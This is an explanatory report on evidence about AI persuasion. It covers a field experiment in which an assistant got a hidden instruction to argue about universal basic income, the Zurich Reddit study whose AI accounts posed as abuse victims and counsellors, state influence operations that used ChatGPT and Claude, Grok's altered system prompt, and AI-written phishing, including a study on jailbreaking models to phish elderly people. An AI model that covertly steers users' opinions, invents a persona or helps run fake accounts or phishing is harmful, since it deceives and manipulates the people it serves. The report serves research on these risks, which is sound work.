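The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, offering to pay them to use a new assistant. Of these, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The assistant ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option, and had the usual features, such as web search and voice. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks, such as planning a trip, to get used to the assistant. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

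In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The control group (1,106) kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

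Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have settled views on it and it connects easily with everyday talk about jobs and money. The model had a hidden instruction to mention UBI in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where it fit naturally. A second model checked the mentions, and if it flagged one in a reply's last paragraph as forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

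### One percentage point against 21

After eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. The covert group had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the assistant argued, compared with everyone who had used the unmodified assistant. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The result counts as statistically significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only for a shift in the expected direction. Weekly surveys with a single question about UBI detected no shift in any of seven weeks.

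The open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as covert persuasion did. Velez and colleagues also turned one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, into a yes-or-no vote. On that measure, covert persuasion raised the share of users on the chatbot's side by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation raised it by 21 points (17 to 25).

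The timing favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. The covert remarks were spread over eight weeks, so some of their effect had time to fade. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect lasted. If about 40% remained after a month, as in the British *Levers* experiments, that would leave 0.14, still four times the covert effect.

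### Where the factor of ten comes from

The covert assistant had trouble with both of Zaller's steps, getting a message to people and getting them to accept it. It mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added a daily economics story and a list of suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention, which would have taken 11 more weeks at the earlier pace.

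The roughly tenfold gap can be split into two factors. If the shift of 0.034 came entirely from the 60% who saw a mention, their average shift was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057. Missing exposure then accounts for a factor of 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7. The remaining factor, 0.36 / 0.057 or about 6.4, is how much weaker passing mentions were than a full conversation.

The calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never saw a mention, and that the researchers recorded every exposure. Neither assumption is certain. The researchers detected mentions by searching for terms related to UBI, so they could have missed an answer that praised cash benefits in other words.

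Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition of exposure, which requires the assistant to have argued its assigned side at least once. Among people who completed the survey, the instruction raised the share who met this definition by 51 percentage points.

| What counts as exposure | Share exposed | Shift per exposed person (standard deviations) | Factor due to missing exposure | Factor due to weaker messages |
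|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of UBI | 60% | 0.057 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| An argument for the assigned side | 51% | 0.068 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

On either definition, reaching every user would at most have doubled the effect. But the interval around 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136, so the factor for weaker messages could be as low as 2.6 or far higher than 5.3.

According to the paper's abstract, the gap exists because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That fits the numbers only if exposure means a real discussion of UBI, not a passing mention. By that definition, hardly anyone in the covert group was exposed, and the missing discussions explain nearly all of the gap.

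The covert mentions were short. The sentences that named UBI had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people who saw any mention had an average of about 3.7 such conversations, so over eight weeks they read very roughly 200 words about UBI, about as many as in the open conversation. The amount of text therefore can't be the whole explanation. Only a little over half of the conversations that mentioned UBI argued the assigned side, and when the assistant was supposed to oppose UBI, it often acknowledged the policy's benefits first.

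The effect of the mentions probably also faded with time. Among the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within a day of the survey, the covert group had shifted by 0.099 standard deviations. That is 0.14 per exposed person, or about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. When the window was widened to a week, the shift fell to 0.059. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the results and people who had just been talking about money may differ from the rest. If the pattern is real, fading explains about half of why the mentions had such a weak effect.

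### Openings the assistant did not use

By one of the researchers' measures, the covert assistant had a fair number of chances to raise UBI. A classifier judged that it could have done so in about 18 conversations with each participant over the eight weeks, and it did so in 11% of them. The classifier may have counted too many chances, but much of the shortfall came from the instruction to stay in the background.

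Velez and colleagues defend this restraint by arguing that a pushier assistant would give itself away, as the chatbot Grok did in 2025. Even with this restraint, on five-point scales, the covert group rated the assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias, and they were 0.14 points less willing to keep using it. These differences are small, and neither trust in the assistant nor actual use of it fell detectably. The usage figures are a weak test, though, because the researchers were paying people to use the assistant. People noticed the open conversation's intent far more often.

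The UBI experiment tested only two sentences per conversation and an open debate. Nobody has tested an assistant that writes a paragraph about UBI at every third opportunity, which might shift opinions several times as much as the two-sentence version and still annoy few people.

One of the paper's checks found no sign that more exposure would have increased the effect, but the experiment would probably have missed such a difference. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from before the treatment to predict how many openings they would offer, and the effect was no larger among people with more predicted openings. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78. If each persuasive conversation had an equal effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, and the standard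 error of such a comparison is about 0.04.

### When the topic comes from the user

Before the launch, the researchers also checked that their models could persuade people. In this test, 1,000 people recruited online had either an openly persuasive conversation about UBI or one on an unrelated topic. DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

In a second check, in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. A hidden instruction had the assistant argue to a randomly chosen group that social media is good for mental health, while the others received a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the later UBI effect and almost half the effect of the open conversation.

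So being hidden does not by itself make persuasion weak. In this test, though, the topic was guaranteed to come up, and the assistant could argue much more freely, making a full case, leaving out the harms and steering web searches toward favourable sources. The test can't show whether the guaranteed topic or the greater freedom mattered more. The researchers had not registered the test in advance, and they compared the one-sided assistant with a balanced one rather than with no discussion of the topic.

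The shift fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. One change in belief lasted longer, and eight weeks later people who had talked with the one-sided assistant still agreed slightly less that scientists consider social media harmful.

A company that wanted to slant its assistant would probably do something more like this than like the UBI experiment, because it wouldn't need to insert a topic if it could tilt the answers to questions users already ask.

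Shopping is a good example, because the customer arrives with a decision to make. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 e-book readers pick a book from a catalogue in which they had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. A chatbot that pushed the sponsored books raised this to 61.2%. When the researchers also told it to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15% reported noticing any bias. The choice mattered little to most of them, since about two-thirds then took a dollar in place of the book.

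Even a short text can change attitudes if it answers a question the reader already has. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health issues. A one-sided AI summary on the page shifted attitudes by about 0.25 standard deviations, without any conversation. The effect on support for related policies was smaller, and the researchers detected it only for summaries that stressed harms. The researchers chose the search topics and measured opinions immediately, so the comparison with eight weeks of UBI remarks is loose, but it suggests that the remarks had a weak effect largely because users were thinking about something else.

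### How often people ask about politics

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger, which is true if people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the 2026 midterm elections in about 0.7%. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports similar figures from 250,000 conversations with Claude in late September. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

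These percentages understate how common politics is among users, because people have many conversations. In the UBI experiment, mentions in 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of the group. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations in April and May. It also notes that Facebook's executives used to point out that political content was only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still worried about its influence on elections.

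The September figures also understate how often people discuss elections with Claude close to a vote. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters tend to know little about these contests and may have few other sources to check an answer against. The UBI experiment ended five weeks before the election, so it missed the period when openings for persuasion are most common and most useful to a persuader.

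*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, at least $187 million in total, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is evidence against a huge effect. But most of that money went on adverts rather than conversations with voters, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect.

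### Small shifts among very many users

An effect can be too small to notice in any one user and still matter if enough people use the assistant. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot campaign that recruits through adverts would win the votes of about 0.04% of the people it reached. Covert persuasion in the UBI experiment shifted about 1% of users on the yes-or-no question. This share is more than 20 times as large because everyone in the group was already using the assistant. Even if the true figure were 0.1%, covert persuasion would still shift a larger share of people than the advert campaign.

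This comparison is rough. The true covert effect could be zero, and Chen's estimate allows for fading. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on more polarised issues and in major elections. Only someone who controls a popular assistant could use this method, and an outside auditor might catch them by regularly asking the assistant the same questions. Still, weak persuasion by an assistant that everybody uses can change more minds than strong persuasion in conversations that few people start.

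The experiment covered one policy in three American states, and its participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than the average voter. It is also hard to know how years of reliance on one assistant would change the effect. People who had trusted the assistant before the treatment moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, though this difference could be due to chance. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and repeated use did more than personalisation to make the model seem close and competent. If greater trust makes people easier to persuade, four weeks of practice with a new assistant is a poor substitute for five years with a familiar one. However, the weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

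### Agents that write first

Users had to start the conversations with the covert assistant. Velez and colleagues did not test agents that start the contact, invent facts or identities, or pick the people most likely to give in. They also measured opinions rather than actions, so their result has little bearing on recruitment.

An agent that writes first can choose the topic, but it has to get a reply. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how some midterm campaigns sent voters AI-written text messages, usually to hear from them and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch for an hour or more, or roughly two to three of every thousand people targeted.

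Response rates this low are much less of an obstacle for an agent that needs only one person's approval, like the one in the UK test. An average over 1,422 users is a poor measure of that kind of risk.

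## Covert AI accounts and influence operations online

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly tried to persuade people with AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The other users thought they were arguing with people and had not agreed to take part in a study, unlike the paid volunteers in the later eight-week experiment. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the researchers used dozens of accounts. A researcher reviewed the comments before posting them, so the AI was not acting autonomously.

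### Invented lives on a debating forum

Some of the accounts based their arguments on invented personal experiences. Linch lists one that posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and one as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Someone who starts a discussion on the forum can award a "delta" to a commenter who changed or seriously challenged their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, which is one for every 13 comments. Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI quiet power to persuade* (2025) reports that they joined more than a thousand discussions, so they earned roughly one delta for every seven or eight discussions.

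PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI comments on Reddit were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and Linch puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of real users. But most people who comment on a forum aren't trying very hard, and many just make a joke or write two lines and leave. Beating 98% of them is a much weaker result than beating the debating champions in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Human users also chose which discussions to join, so the comparison was not randomised.

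A delta is a public acknowledgement, which someone may give out of politeness, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. The totals also don't separate the deltas the accounts earned with their arguments from those they earned with invented biographies. An opinion about abuse carries weight when it seems to come from a trauma counsellor, whatever the argument.

Linch compares the result with an internal test at OpenAI, in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments for the same forum at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Linch takes the jump to the 98th percentile as a sign that laboratory tests may underestimate what models can do. But the contractors only rated how persuasive an argument seemed, so the two percentiles measure different things. Linch finds it more informative that the models lied so easily. Linch also argues that the study's bad ethics made it more realistic,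 because an AI system trying to seize power wouldn't follow research ethics either.

Engagement was also close to guaranteed, because everyone who starts a discussion on the forum is asking for counterarguments. But the experiment was less artificial than other persuasion studies, since the participants were unpaid and did not know they were in a study. It is reasonable evidence that covert and dishonest AI persuasion can work on people who are already listening.

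The Zurich team had preregistered the study, and the university's ethics committee had approved it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by the approval despite the lack of informed consent, but gave the principal investigator a warning. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then told the outlet that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

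The figures come from a draft and from press reports, which lack the full methods and data other researchers would need to check them. Few ethics committees are likely to approve a repeat.

### Plenty of output, few readers

Influence operations are organised, usually covert campaigns by states, companies or groups to shift opinion. Unlike the Zurich team, their operators rarely publish results, so most of what outsiders know comes from the AI companies whose models they use. OpenAI rates many of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which the disinformation researcher Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. The scale measures how far a message travels, not whether anyone believes it. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and finds no audience beyond its own accounts. In Category 4, its claims reach the mainstream media. In Category 5, celebrities or other prominent people repeat them,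 and in Category 6, they lead to a policy response or include a call for violence.

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Tadepalli notes that several of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

Two campaigns from China did little better two years later. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that posed as ordinary Americans and posted comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American tariffs and technology policy in short comments and cartoons. One of its users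 called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no visible engagement, and it placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1.

OpenAI has a stake in both subjects, because it depends on data centres and because accounts linked to the second campaign had falsely claimed that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's claim that the campaigns were significant, though there is less reason to doubt its finding that hardly anyone paid attention to them.

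The operators of the data centre campaign knew they needed an audience. One of their work reports, which they had ChatGPT edit, set out a plan for Facebook: build believable everyday personas, have the accounts interact with one another, buy advertisements, test which topics worked, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook closed the first ones. ChatGPT made the comments easy to produce, but the rest of the plan still took work and money.

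The gap between output and audience is easiest to see in three operations for which OpenAI published details.

| Operation | What it produced | Visible audience |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News (Russia) | 50 YouTube videos, 56 TikTok videos and posts on X | About 255,000 YouTube views; no post by its core X account had more than four reposts |
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Comments and cartoons, in languages including English, Italian, Japanese and Chinese | Little or no engagement with most posts |
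| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Nearly 100 published articles; batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes or replies for the comments; one outlet that ran the articles had almost 2 million Facebook followers |

These audience figures don't measure how many people were persuaded, and some are poor measures even of how many people were reached. The 255,000 views of Stop News average 5,100 per video, but a view can last only a few seconds, and OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them. On TikTok, views ranged from 87 to 63,300, so an average is a poor guide to a typical video. Follower counts can be even less reliable. In another operation, Vague Focus, one X account had 17,000 followers, but the account dated from 2014, when it had a different name, and had then posted nothing for almost ten years. OpenAI considers this typical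 of a hijacked account, whose followers signed up for different content.

Anthropic reported a more automated case in April 2025. A company that sold influence to several political clients had used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the comments and decided when an account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but it is unknown how many of those users changed their minds or even noticed. None of the posts went viral, though the operators seem to have cared more about building lasting relationships.

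In January 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that influence operators had used its Gemini model to do research, translate, create personas and write drafts. Iranian operators accounted for about three-quarters of this use. Google found that Gemini had made the operators more productive but saw no new kind of capability.

Covert influence operations attract readers mostly through factors that predate AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes engagement mainly to factors such as the popularity of the posting accounts, and AI-generated content did not seem decisive by itself.

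### Borrowing someone else's audience

The Iranian operation in the table avoided this problem by writing for publications that already had readers. Its operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to editors, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. About a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, published or republished the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and help write the pitches.

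That is only six or seven articles a month, which a language model can easily write. But each article needed one editor's approval, and then appeared under the outlet's name. The same operators' social media comments, which needed no approval, got almost no response. Mass persuasion here depended on first persuading an editor. The outlet's 2 million followers are an upper limit on the articles' audience, because few followers of a page read any particular article.

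Another method is to invent an institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, the operation used ChatGPT to write posts and comments in several languages that directed readers to the institute's website, which used copied academic work and expert profiles to appear authoritative. The site listed the UN children's agency UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes the reach as modest, noting that most posts had few views and that OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3. The institute disputes the reporting.

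The most successful operation OpenAI has found came to light on 8 October 2026. It was a Russian operation targeting Latin America, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark" after a fake persona, Mia Clark. It was also the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, says they impersonated officials, planted false stories in real news outlets, and tricked schools into holding events for use as propaganda. Some of their claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

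They also ran a research centre that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people, who apparently did honest research and didn't know they were working for Russians. Recruiting them took no unusual persuasive skill, only an ordinary job offer.

AI played a smaller part than the Category 5 rating might suggest. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated, but they mostly used it to write reports to a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. Some of the claimed successes come from those reports to their superior, which the operators had a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI said both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

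### GoLaxy and the warning about swarms

In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appears to have planned a more automated operation. According to the documents, GoLaxy had built a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals, and produces tailored messages through realistic fake personas. The company had apparently applied its tools to Hong Kong and Taiwan's 2024 election, and had assembled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied the main allegations.

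The documents are good evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions but poor evidence of its effect, because a company that sells propaganda tools has an incentive to describe them as powerful, and nobody has published figures on how many people the personas reached. The Vanderbilt researchers did not report that GoLaxy had run a campaign in the United States. The detailed profiles may also matter less than they seem to, since personalisation added so little to persuasion in the British experiments.

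*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a January 2026 article in *Science* by Daniel Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, defines a swarm as many AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adjust to how people respond, and need little human supervision. Older bot networks are easy to spot because they repeat the same message. A swarm could join a community, learn how its members talk, and test thousands of variations of a message to see which ones spread.

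The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others around them seem to think, so a few hundred fake accounts posing as neighbours and agreeing with one another could shift opinion even if none of them makes a good argument. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* likewise suggests that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than the persuasiveness of single messages.

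The *Science* article is a warning by a group of experts and reports no experiment of its own. Its argument is based on research into social influence, on persuasion experiments and on what current agents can do, all of which have decent support. Its further claim that a swarm could change the opinions of a large population is a forecast.

Some parts of a swarm already exist. In Anthropic's influence-for-hire case, a model chose the actions of 100 accounts. The operators of the data centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. In the UK government test, a couple of invented people were enough to make Demir briefly doubt his warning.

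But fake accounts that agree with each other persuade no one if real people don't see their posts, which is roughly what happened to the Chinese campaigns. Swarms might overcome this if their likes and replies caused a platform's recommendation system to show the posts to real people. Platforms have fought this tactic for years, and it's hard to say whether more convincing fake accounts will evade improved detection. The danger is probably greatest in small communities, such as a local group or the discussion page of a software project, where 20 accounts can look like a majority.

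### Grok's audience

An AI service that people already use has none of these difficulties. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid* calls the users of such services a captive audience, and ChatGPT and similar tools have hundreds of millions of weekly users. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds into the social network X, crudely demonstrated what access to such an audience makes possible.

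On 14 May 2025, users who tagged xAI's chatbot Grok with questions about baseball, software or a funny video got answers about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Elon Musk had promoted and that courts and researchers have rejected. Grok called the claim disputed in some replies, and in others it wrote that its creators had instructed it to treat the claim as real. The behaviour lasted for hours, and xAI blamed it on an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. The company promised to publish those instructions from then on and to set up round-the-clock monitoring.

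Users had come to Grok, so no one had to find their addresses or create fake accounts to reach them. One edit to a prompt changed the answers for all of them at once, whereas the Iranian operators spent 15 months placing their articles.

Nobody measured whether the replies persuaded anyone, but it seems unlikely that many people were persuaded. The replies were so far off the subject that users noticed immediately and the episode became a joke. An attempt this clumsy is a poor guide to what a more careful one would do. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, users would probably have taken much longer to notice it. The people asking would also have wanted an answer on that subject, unlike the users who got stray remarks in the eight-week experiment.

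The commentary in Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026; roughly, "AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you") argues that if one AI service becomes the entry point for search, shopping and political information, even a small effect per conversation gives its owner great power. It adds that people have feared every new communication technology in this way and have often overestimated it.

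### Why so little effect is visible

Chatbots can out-argue debating champions, and anyone can rent one for little money, but AI persuasion has not clearly decided any election, and no influence operation has clearly used it to shift a country's public opinion. Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. Linch is less certain, but gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader in persuasiveness.

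The best-supported explanation is that attention is scarce, and Simon adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot campaign costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign manager, but it is much smaller than one would expect if the cost of writing the messages were the main obstacle.

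Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably don't hold their views very strongly, and that they trust the AI by default. Outside a study, people may be more suspicious. Experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) provide some evidence against this. Participants debated a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino found that many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it.

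The result on exercise times may not carry over to abortion, because people may defend a political identity against anyone. If it does, covert accounts give up an advantage by posing as people. It would also suggest that distrust of AI as such is unlikely to explain much of the missing effect, though distrust of unknown accounts with an obvious agenda might.

Competition could also hide an effect. Only one side speaks in an experiment, but in an election the other side can reply and may use the same model. If both sides were highly persuasive, the vote totals would stay about the same even if many people had changed their minds. This explanation fits the US midterms only partly, because one party paid for most of the AI-generated advertising, though its opponents had plenty of ordinary advertising to reply with.

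Slow adoption may also explain the lack of effects so far. AI's clearest advantage over human experts is in long conversations full of facts, and hardly anyone has used it that way at scale, even in the midterms. The operations in OpenAI's reports mostly produced short comments, which are among the least persuasive uses of a language model that anyone has tested. If slow adoption is the main reason, the lack of effects is weak evidence of what will happen once campaigns learn to use the technology. Scarce attention would still limit those campaigns.

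The strongest objection to Tadepalli is that OpenAI can report only on operations that used its models and that it caught. It has noted that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese models run on the operators' own computers, which no American company can observe. That phrase came from a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on a wider set of operations, which OpenAI took as a sign of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort. OpenAI learned about that effort mainly through these editing requests.

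An influence operation's successes can stay hidden even after the operation is detected. OpenAI rated the public side of Vague Focus at the low end of Category 2 but said it had too little evidence to judge the operation's social engineering and other covert work. Successful persuasion is also harder to detect than fraud, because people who have changed their minds about a tariff have no missing money to notice and report.

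Tadepalli also argues from experience that the bot accounts on X are easy to recognise and that it is hard to imagine one of them changing anybody's mind. But people recognise only the bad ones. On r/changemyview, a heavily moderated forum whose members read arguments closely, AI accounts collected deltas (awards for changing a user's view) for four months, and the moderators didn't know until the researchers told them.

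His evidence on foreign operations is also out of date. He cites the 2024 report, in which no operation scored above Category 2, but he was writing in November 2026, a month after OpenAI had put Dark Clark in Category 5. Dark Clark shows that operations that use AI can succeed. It does little to weaken his main claim, though, because it succeeded largely through forged emails, hired researchers and planted stories.

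Hidden successes can't be very large, however. An operation that persuaded millions of people would leave views, shares and sudden changes in the polls for others to find. An effect of a percentage point or less in a national vote could easily stay hidden, as could a campaign aimed at a few dozen people whose decisions matter, such as editors or officials. Public threat reports mostly count followers and views, so they would probably miss such a targeted campaign altogether.

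## Automated phishing and romance scams

A successful fraud, unlike a change of opinion, leaves a record, such as a click logged by a web server or a payment from a bank account. Because many frauds begin with unsolicited contact, these records provide the best data on how often people act on such messages and how much each attempt costs.

Phishing uses a single message to try to get the recipient to open a link or hand over a password. Spear phishing tailors that message to one person, which used to require a human to research the target first. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks getting a stranger to reply, building a friendship or romance, and then steering the victim into a fake investment.

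### Who does the typing

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with strangers or built up their trust, mostly by typing from scripts. Managers and specialists then took over to get the money. Because each conversation took up a worker's time, the scammers dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept having doubts.

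All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a gang that relied on AI alone to build trust. Trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models, though Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices to change that.

### How many people click

Discussions of AI phishing usually start with an experiment by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They recruited 101 people at universities and sent each one of four kinds of email: an ordinary phishing email, one written by human experts, one researched and written entirely by an AI tool, or one written by the tool and checked by a person. AI matched the experts, after doing worse than experts in *Devising and Detecting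 Phishing* (2023). A journal article published in 2026 reports the same experiment and click rates, so it is not a replication.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 volunteers from seniors' groups in California. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of personalised AI phishing, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeting all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

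| Study | People | Clicked after AI-written emails | Clicked after other emails | Cost per personalised AI email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 30–44% | Generic 19–28%, expert 69–79% | Not measured |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 54% (56% with human checks) | Generic 12%, expert 54% | 4 cents |
| Heiding and Lermen | 108 | 11% | No comparison group | Not measured |
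| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | Personalised 10.0%, generic 3.7% | Generic 4.1%, personalised by hand 24.2% | 3 cents |

The 54% figure is a poor guide to what a criminal could expect. Each group in that experiment had only about 25 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The participants had signed up, named their field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing, so an email about research in their field would hardly have surprised them. The German employees had not volunteered, and their university had warned them a week earlier that fake phishing emails were coming. The German study also used small models that ran on the researchers' own hardware. A criminal with a better model and unsuspecting targets would probably get more than 10%.

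The two experiments also had different results when comparing AI with skilled people. In the first, the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate one for each recipient. In the second, a phishing researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 people, using the same kind of public information as the AI, and got more than twice the AI's click rate. The second comparison is fairer, although it involved only one human writer and much weaker models than criminals can now use.

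In the German study, personalisation a little less than doubled the click rate among people with information about them online. About 600 of these people got generic emails, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Personalisation almost tripled the click rate according to the study's abstract, and raised it by a factor of 2.4 according to BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, from one of the institutes involved. These headline figures overstate the effect because only people with online information could get personalised emails, while most generic emails went to people without any, who clicked less.

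Personalisation barely affected click rates among the third of people with the most information online. Of these, 6.3% clicked on a personalised email, compared with 5% to 6% of similar people who got a generic one. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and strayed from the details that make an email convincing.

Without personalisation, AI-written phishing emails seem to have little advantage over human-written ones except lower cost. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested both kinds on roughly 9,000 university employees and found them about equally effective. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) and *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how convincing or suspicious AI-written phishing seemed, but did not measure whether they clicked.

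### A week of messages from a stranger

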